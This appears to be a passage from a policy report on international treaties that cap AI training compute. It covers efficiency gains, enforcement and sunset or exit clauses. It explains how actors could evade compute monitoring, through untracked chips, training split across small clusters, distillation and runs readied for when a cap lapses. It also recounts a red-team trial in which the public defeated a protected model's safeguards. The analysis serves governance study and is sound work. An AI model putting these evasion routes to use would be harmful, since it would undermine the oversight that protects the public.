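| Yearly fall | Basis | Size of run at signing that a ban-line run matches after five years | Years until work at the ban line fits below the monitoring line |
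|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 8 times the ban line | 11.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's pooled rate | 98 times | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | MIRI draft | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7,800 times | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000 times | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 780 million times | 1.1 |

At the threefold rate, a lawful run in year five would be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. After about four years and two months, work that the treaty barred at signing would need no approval, even if nobody had broken or amended it. The last row's rate is not believable as a five-year forecast, but even one year of it would use up most of the margin between the two thresholds.

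A smooth rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and inspectors might get no warning of the next jump.

### How a cap could slow the decline

All these rates come from a period when developers were using far more compute each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A treaty would stop that growth, and some of the efficiency gains might stop too.

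Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. At small scales, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, while earlier work had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

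A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, the slowest rate in the table. Planning on that rate would be rash because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI ban line. They also left out post-training and did not measure gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the progress. From the same results, Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would use up the hundredfold margin in under six years.

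Research on efficiency would also continue under a cap, though probably more slowly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations, nine of which took negligible compute to develop. For the others, the compute used in experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The monitoring line probably loses its effect faster than the ban line. A developer working below the monitoring line may only want to reproduce an existing capability, and can do so with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97 percent of the larger one's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation helps much less at the ban line if the developer wants to surpass the best existing model, since there is no better model to copy.

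AI could also speed up the research itself. Tadepalli modelled what happens when AI systems do more of the work while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress became self-accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. If progress did accelerate this way, any constant yearly rate would be too low.

A treaty that does not restrict research should probably plan for a twofold to tenfold fall each year. A hundredfold margin would then last between two and about six and a half years.

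### Lowering the limit to keep up

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect any fixed threshold to become outdated soon. Governments could lower the thresholds as training gets more efficient, and several drafts provide for this, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

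At that rate, holding capability constant for five years would require lowering the MIRI ban line to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the monitoring line to 4 × 10^19. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, one chip could reach the new monitoring line in 23 hours. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a home computer could reach the line in three to ten days. Inspectors cannot watch every home computer, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try.

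They therefore propose restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make it easier to monitor. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research without them.

### Enforcement powers that weaken without expiring

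A government's legal power to track chips or deny them to a rival can last for decades but gradually stop working, whereas snapback had full force until a known date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a power could weaken. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to act early, but also reports much of the evidence that they still have time.

As AI chips become more powerful, the number of chips becomes a poorer measure of total computing power. Epoch AI reports that the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of chips providing one-thousandth of that power and somebody assembled them in one place, they could complete a run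 at the MIRI ban line in about 12 days. This is why Barnett cares more about the absolute number of untracked chips than about their share of the total. Smuggling adds to that number, and so do lawful sales to smaller countries, where the stock of AI chips is growing rapidly.

Developers could also split a training run among many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, but fifty such clusters could do it in a month, plus the time lost exchanging data over ordinary networks. Leading companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods for training this way in 2026. Inspectors could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for telltale internet traffic, although Barnett doubts that looking at traffic would catch a competent adversary.

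There is less evidence that new producers will undermine export controls soon. Broadcom's growth means Nvidia is not the only large supplier, but a new supplier can use existing factories. Barnett notes that a few plants still make virtually all high-end AI chips, that a handful of firms supply the specialised memory and manufacturing equipment, and that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Governments can therefore control new chips much more easily than they can find those already sold.

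Capability gained after the main training run is a bigger problem. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and users can get better results by letting them run for longer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks reasoning improved results as much as the Transformer did, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has clearly sped up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, but that cap does not limit how long anyone runs the finished model.

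Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Denying chips therefore changes from a strong measure to a weak one once a dangerous model exists.

Large amounts of compute still matter a lot. Companies would have little reason to keep paying for much larger training runs if better software could fully replace compute. Running a model long enough to make it dangerous may also take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Tadepalli uses an estimate that more compute accounts for 54 percent of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. On this evidence, control over chips still gives real leverage in late 2026.

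The E3 could count back from 18 October 2025 to find the last day on which snapback would work. Governments enforcing a fixed limit on AI have no such date. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. A government whose enforcement power is fading still faces pressure to use that power before losing it, but cannot calculate the last day on which it would work. The government may act years too early, or learn that it has waited too long only when the power fails.

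### Treaty clocks and AI progress

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

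Proposed treaty procedures are slow compared with the pace of technical change. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and a review conference every three years.

| Procedure | Length | Growth in time horizon at the current pace | Growth if compute stopped increasing |
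|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's notice period | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| MIRI draft's notice period | 12 months | 10-fold | 2.9-fold |
| MIRI draft's review cycle | 36 months | About 1,000-fold | 24-fold |

The last column allows for the chance that an agreement would slow progress. In the estimate that Tadepalli uses, software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons. If compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its old pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 7.8 months (3.6 / 0.46). Ho and colleagues imply a similar slowdown, since about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year would have come without extra compute. The software share could be anywhere from 31 to 71 percent, which gives a doubling time of 5 to 12 months. Effective research restrictions would lengthen the doubling time further.

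The three-year figures are the least reliable, because few trends this steep last for ten doublings. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But even in the slower case, a review every three years is far too infrequent for setting the thresholds. At the threefold rate, the ban line would permit the equivalent of a run 27 times larger by the time ministers met. The MIRI draft lets a technical body change the thresholds between reviews, so that they don't depend on the conference.

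The notice periods look more adequate, as long as the limits stay in force until the notice runs out. The danger comes afterwards, because a state that left after five years could combine all the efficiency gains made in those years with as many chips as it could gather. It could then advance much faster in its first months outside the agreement than the yearly rates suggest.

### A limit that becomes too strict

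A fixed limit can also remain in force after it is no longer needed. Researchers may learn to make powerful models safe, and the treaty would then hold back medicine, science and economic growth for little benefit. Finke warns that an agreement with no condition for relaxing it may continue after the signatories have dealt with the risks, and that some groups may work to keep it in place even then. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal gives up useful capabilities. Their draft would allow exceptions for some specialised training, such as narrow medical models, but the general limit would apply to both safe and unsafe methods.

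Efficiency gains loosen a fixed limit over time, but the pace does not depend on progress in safety research. Developers could build more capable models under the same limit even if safety research had made no progress. If research restrictions stopped efficiency gains, the limit would stay as tight as when it was signed, however much safety research had achieved.

Suppose that five years after signing, researchers had a well-tested way to train a safe model, but it took 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would forbid that training run, but would allow a developer to train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP using a more efficient and less safe method.

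## Proposed end dates and exit conditions for AI agreements

A compute limit can become too loose or too strict within a few years, so an AI agreement needs a way to change or end it. Most published proposals focus on the restrictions and cover this only briefly, but two treat it in detail. Finke would end the agreement after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue, while the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date.

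### Seven ways to decide when to loosen a limit

Finke assumes that China and the NATO states have signed an agreement with a cap on training compute like MIRI's. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so a government complies mainly to protect its reputation. When a relaxation condition is met, the cap rises by a step, and a large enough rise amounts to ending the agreement.

Each possible condition is judged on four criteria. It is accurate if it tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a government can still leave the agreement after changing its mind about the risks. It has precedent if earlier agreements used it successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that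 governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
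| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is familiar and anyone can check it, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect no renewal can also use the agreement's last years to prepare for its expiry, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments.

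An agreement with no relaxation condition would not have to last forever, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty if they all consent. One party alone could leave only in narrow cases, such as an unforeseen change that destroys the basis on which it signed. Finke thinks that an outsider suddenly able to overtake the signatories might count. (The text of the paper rates the precedent for this option as low, and the table rates it as medium.)

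Progress in preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but nobody has settled how to measure it.

### Five years to agree on a test

Finke therefore recommends that limits on AI apply from the start and that the signatories spend five years on the harder question of what should justify loosening them. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed themselves to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions in time, they could agree to two more years or let the agreement end.

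A good argument for this order is that two governments that can't agree today on what safe AI would look like might still sign a five-year agreement, and by the end they would have seen how safety research fares under a cap. Koremenos argues for short first terms because they allow the same kind of learning.

If the limits lapse by default when governments fail to agree, a government that wants them gone only has to keep refusing, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. Even if every government wanted some limit, it could lapse because each rejected the others' conditions, which is roughly how the Syria investigation ended. The side that minds expiry less can also hold out for weak conditions. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of signatories could be enough. That would stop a minor signatory from blocking agreement, but any workable subset would include the United States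 and China, and either could still refuse.

If talks fail, the plan becomes the fixed time limit that scored low on accuracy. Companies could again prepare for the end date, because they could lawfully own huge clusters for running existing models. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ban line, in about 23 days. A company could have the code and data ready on the day the cap lapsed.

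The four months' notice of withdrawal, which Finke based on how fast a data centre can be built, is meant for a different emergency, in which an outsider has acquired enough chips to match the signatories and they want to be free of the agreement before it can use them. That notice has to be short. The notice period in the MIRI draft protects the states that stay, which want it to be long because they need time to make sure that the leaver is not about to race ahead. No single notice period serves both purposes well. Four months is fairly short by general treaty practice, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

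Several treaty facts in the paper's appendix are wrong. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six. Washington and Moscow extended New START two days before it expired, not a month before. The 2002 Moscow Treaty did not replace START, which ran until 2009. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing, not at the end of a "24-year period."

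The five-year and four-month figures do not depend on any of these. The Washington treaty matters more because Finke cites its relative success as a reason to drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could catch up. The treaty bound its members for more than a decade without a general right to leave, but Japan then ended it on the first date the text allowed. Its record is therefore weak support for expecting a treaty without an exit to last.

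### The MIRI draft's unlimited term

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem). They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments would also need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. An agreement designed for a long halt would still let leaders end it early if the problems turned out to be easier than expected.

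However, ending it early also takes agreement. An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and MIRI says it may never have others. Those two can amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. A technical body can revise the training thresholds, but either council member can veto the change. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

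The emergency power is therefore a small sunset clause of its own, and it doesn't solve the most likely problem, which is that the legal limit continues by default but loosens in practice as training becomes more efficient. A government that wants a looser limit can veto every reduction. Thirty days is enough to respond to a sudden discovery but does little about the steady trend, because a fixed limit loosens by only about 20 percent in a month even if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year.

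An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, instead had a 15-member council seek consensus on a threshold change for 24 hours and then decide by majority. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes could have been enough, and neither Washington nor Beijing could have blocked the change alone. Scher and colleagues say that requiring fewer parties makes the later draft quicker to modify, which is true while the two governments agree. The older rule would have kept the thresholds up to date during a dispute between them, but it seems unlikely that either would sign it.

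The draft's three-yearly review conferences are modelled on the NPT's five-yearly ones. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that three of those in a row have failed. The NPT survived these failures because its central promise, not to acquire nuclear weapons, needs no updating. The AI thresholds do need updating, and a failed review would leave them in force at their old values.

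A limit could also get stuck at too strict a level. If research restrictions worked and safety improved, one council member could keep the cap in place by declining to raise it, much as the United States kept the embargo on Iraq.

This is what critics mean when they say the draft has no exit plan. They add that restricting AI research would also slow safety research, and so delay the point at which anyone could safely leave. Defenders reply that the draft creates a body with the power to change the rules, and that better-informed people should judge when it is safe to leave, once developers can present credible evidence of safety. They say any detailed test written now would be guesswork. That is a fair reason to leave the content of the test for later, and Finke defers it for the same reason. But it does not answer the worry about procedure, because the drafters can decide now whether one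 government should be able to ignore whatever evidence exists in 2035.

### Leaving the MIRI agreement

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it must prove that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must also hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

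A state that withdraws can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may respond with sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes. The draft makes these a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues raise the obvious test case, North Korea. It left the NPT to build weapons, and sanctions did not stop it. Other members still do not recognise its withdrawal as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, but treating North Korea as bound has not restored inspections. The MIRI draft avoids this legal dispute by exposing a state to force whether or not its withdrawal was valid. Chips in declared buildings are also easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant.

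But a government that leaves in order to build AI is unlikely to give up its chips first. The clause would then work only if other states were ready to attack. For the two states that matter most, that means one nuclear power must be ready to bomb another's data centres. I expect the clause to restrain smaller countries far more than its main targets.

### Conditions without dates, and dates that are not terms

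Other proposals name a condition or a length of time, but rarely a legal term for the agreement. In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Setting conditions like these without a date is reasonable in a petition, but treaty negotiators would have to agree on how many dissenting scientists break a consensus, and how to measure public support in a country without free elections.

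*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a first set of measures that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly. The 20-year figure is a target for how well the measures work, not an expiry date.

The same goes for the year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen describing development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Larsen's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, also describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

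*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a permanent pause for two reasons. The pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse circumstances, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. If a secret project had a 2 percent chance of success each year, its chance of succeeding would be about 10 percent over five years, 18 percent over ten and 33 percent over twenty. A longer halt is worth that added risk only if safety researchers use the time well. Scher and colleagues say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement.

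### Who decides that a condition has been met

The condition for easing sanctions on Iran in January 2016 worked because the IAEA could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium. The conditions proposed for AI are much harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest a safety research field with a years-long record of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They say the details are open to debate, and the draft agreement's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions.

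One option Finke considers is a council of experts that would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the council's conclusion because they care more about unemployment, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. If the conclusion were binding, some governments would not sign. If governments kept the final say, as Finke recommends, any government with a vote could block relaxation of the agreement for reasons unrelated to safety.

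A narrower technical test leaves less room for opinion, but a system can pass it and still be unsafe. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so an inspector who had certified the system after the first trial would have been wrong.

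Counting incidents is even easier, but the count is also easier to manipulate. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke warns that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A government that wanted to end the limits could leave incidents unreported. A few years with few incidents under a cap would also be poor evidence about the more powerful systems built after the cap ended.

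If the condition is a joint global project, a state whose membership is required can prevent relaxation by staying out.

Whichever government is behind in AI would want to block a higher cap. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead, so Washington would have the most to regain from a higher cap, and Beijing would have a reason to find the safety evidence unconvincing. If China gained the advantage in chips and power supply, their interests would switch. Either government could be sincere in its position, but the other would be unable to tell.

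This problem is acute in Plan A, which would let the United States and China each destroy the other's AI chips, though whichever did so would lose its own in return. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before either side destroys chips. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes a worrying advance in 2031, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either state would sign on those terms. Radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but warnings about AI would come from experts known for disagreeing.

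One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and thought even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. Even if that is right, the reply does not address the critic's point about getting governments to join.

Limiting AI systems' abilities instead of compute might avoid much of this. For example, governments could ban any system that can copy itself without human help. Finke thinks such a ban would need no relaxation condition because it targets the danger directly. But nobody has a definition of such abilities that would withstand a developer's attempts to evade it, and inspectors would learn that a model had a banned ability only after it was trained.

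### Five design choices

Negotiators could combine parts of these plans with mechanisms from older agreements. The table lists the main trade-offs. "Inferred" in the last column means that the application to AI is drawn from the earlier cases rather than from a published proposal.

| Design | Benefit | Cost in willingness to join | Risk of abuse | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties that outlast the limit | Cheating in the final months can still be punished | A state stays exposed after it has complied | A rival revives a weak accusation | Inferred from snapback |
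| Extension after a finding of violation | A cheat cannot wait for the end date | States fear biased findings | The finder can prolong the limit at will | Inferred from Resolution 2231 |
| Scheduled tightening | Doing nothing no longer loosens the limit | States accept future limits whose effects they cannot foresee | One state refuses relief when the schedule proves too steep | Harstad, for climate; inferred for AI |
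| Automatic continuation | Refusing to vote does not end the limit | States lose a guaranteed end | One state keeps the limit for unrelated reasons | MIRI draft; Harstad |
| Duties that survive exit | Leaving gives no head start | Joining is hard to reverse | Others use the duties to disarm a rival | MIRI draft |

**Penalties.** The MIRI draft's Protective Actions have no end date, but they are meant to stop dangerous work rather than punish past violations, and a party must end them once the threat has gone. To punish a banned training run that inspectors discover a year later, the draft relies on the council, which can call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. An agreement with an end date would need a similar power that lasted for some years after that date, since a secret run may take weeks and discovering it may take much longer.

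**Findings of violation.** An agreement could stay in force past its end date if a member is found in violation. Resolution 2231 had a similar rule, because it would not terminate if snapback had already restored the sanctions. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a related one: a member that is at war when its 12 months' notice runs out stays bound until it is no longer at war. For AI, the difficulty is deciding who makes the finding. Under the MIRI draft the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, and even a challenge inspection on its own soil. Each country's intelligence services could still reach their own conclusions, but those would not extend the agreement. Under snapback, by contrast, one government's complaint was enough to start the process. The JCPOA's rule for access to suspicious sites, five votes out of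 eight, falls between the two, but it needs more than two members to work.

**Scheduled tightening.** A schedule would lower the cap by a set factor each year unless the council voted to stop. A government that wanted a looser limit would then need the other's consent. Errors in the schedule would still compound. If the cap fell threefold a year while the compute requirement fell only twofold, the limit would be about 7.6 times stricter after five years than at signing. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, the limit would be 32 times looser, compared with 7,800 times looser under a fixed cap. The schedule could not run for long, because within about five years the cap would reach computers too small for inspectors to watch.

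**Automatic continuation.** Finke's plan would work very differently if the limits continued after year five unless the signatories agreed to end them. Indonesia's 1995 proposal for the NPT worked this way. A signatory would give up less than it appears to, as long as it could still withdraw on four months' notice. It could no longer let the agreement lapse quietly, and would have to withdraw publicly and give its reasons.

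**Duties after exit.** Duties that continue after a state leaves could deter states from joining. Scher and colleagues respond that states outside the agreement would get no advanced chips, so they would gain little by refusing to join. This argument is persuasive for countries that import their chips, but much less so for the United States and China, which would be the ones withholding chips from others.

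They also mention hardware that would make the duties harder to escape, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, so that a country leaving the agreement could not keep its chips running by refusing to cooperate. But the critic of Plan A points out that a government could use the switches for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both sides' chips, and an American president who foresaw this would have good reason not to install the switches.
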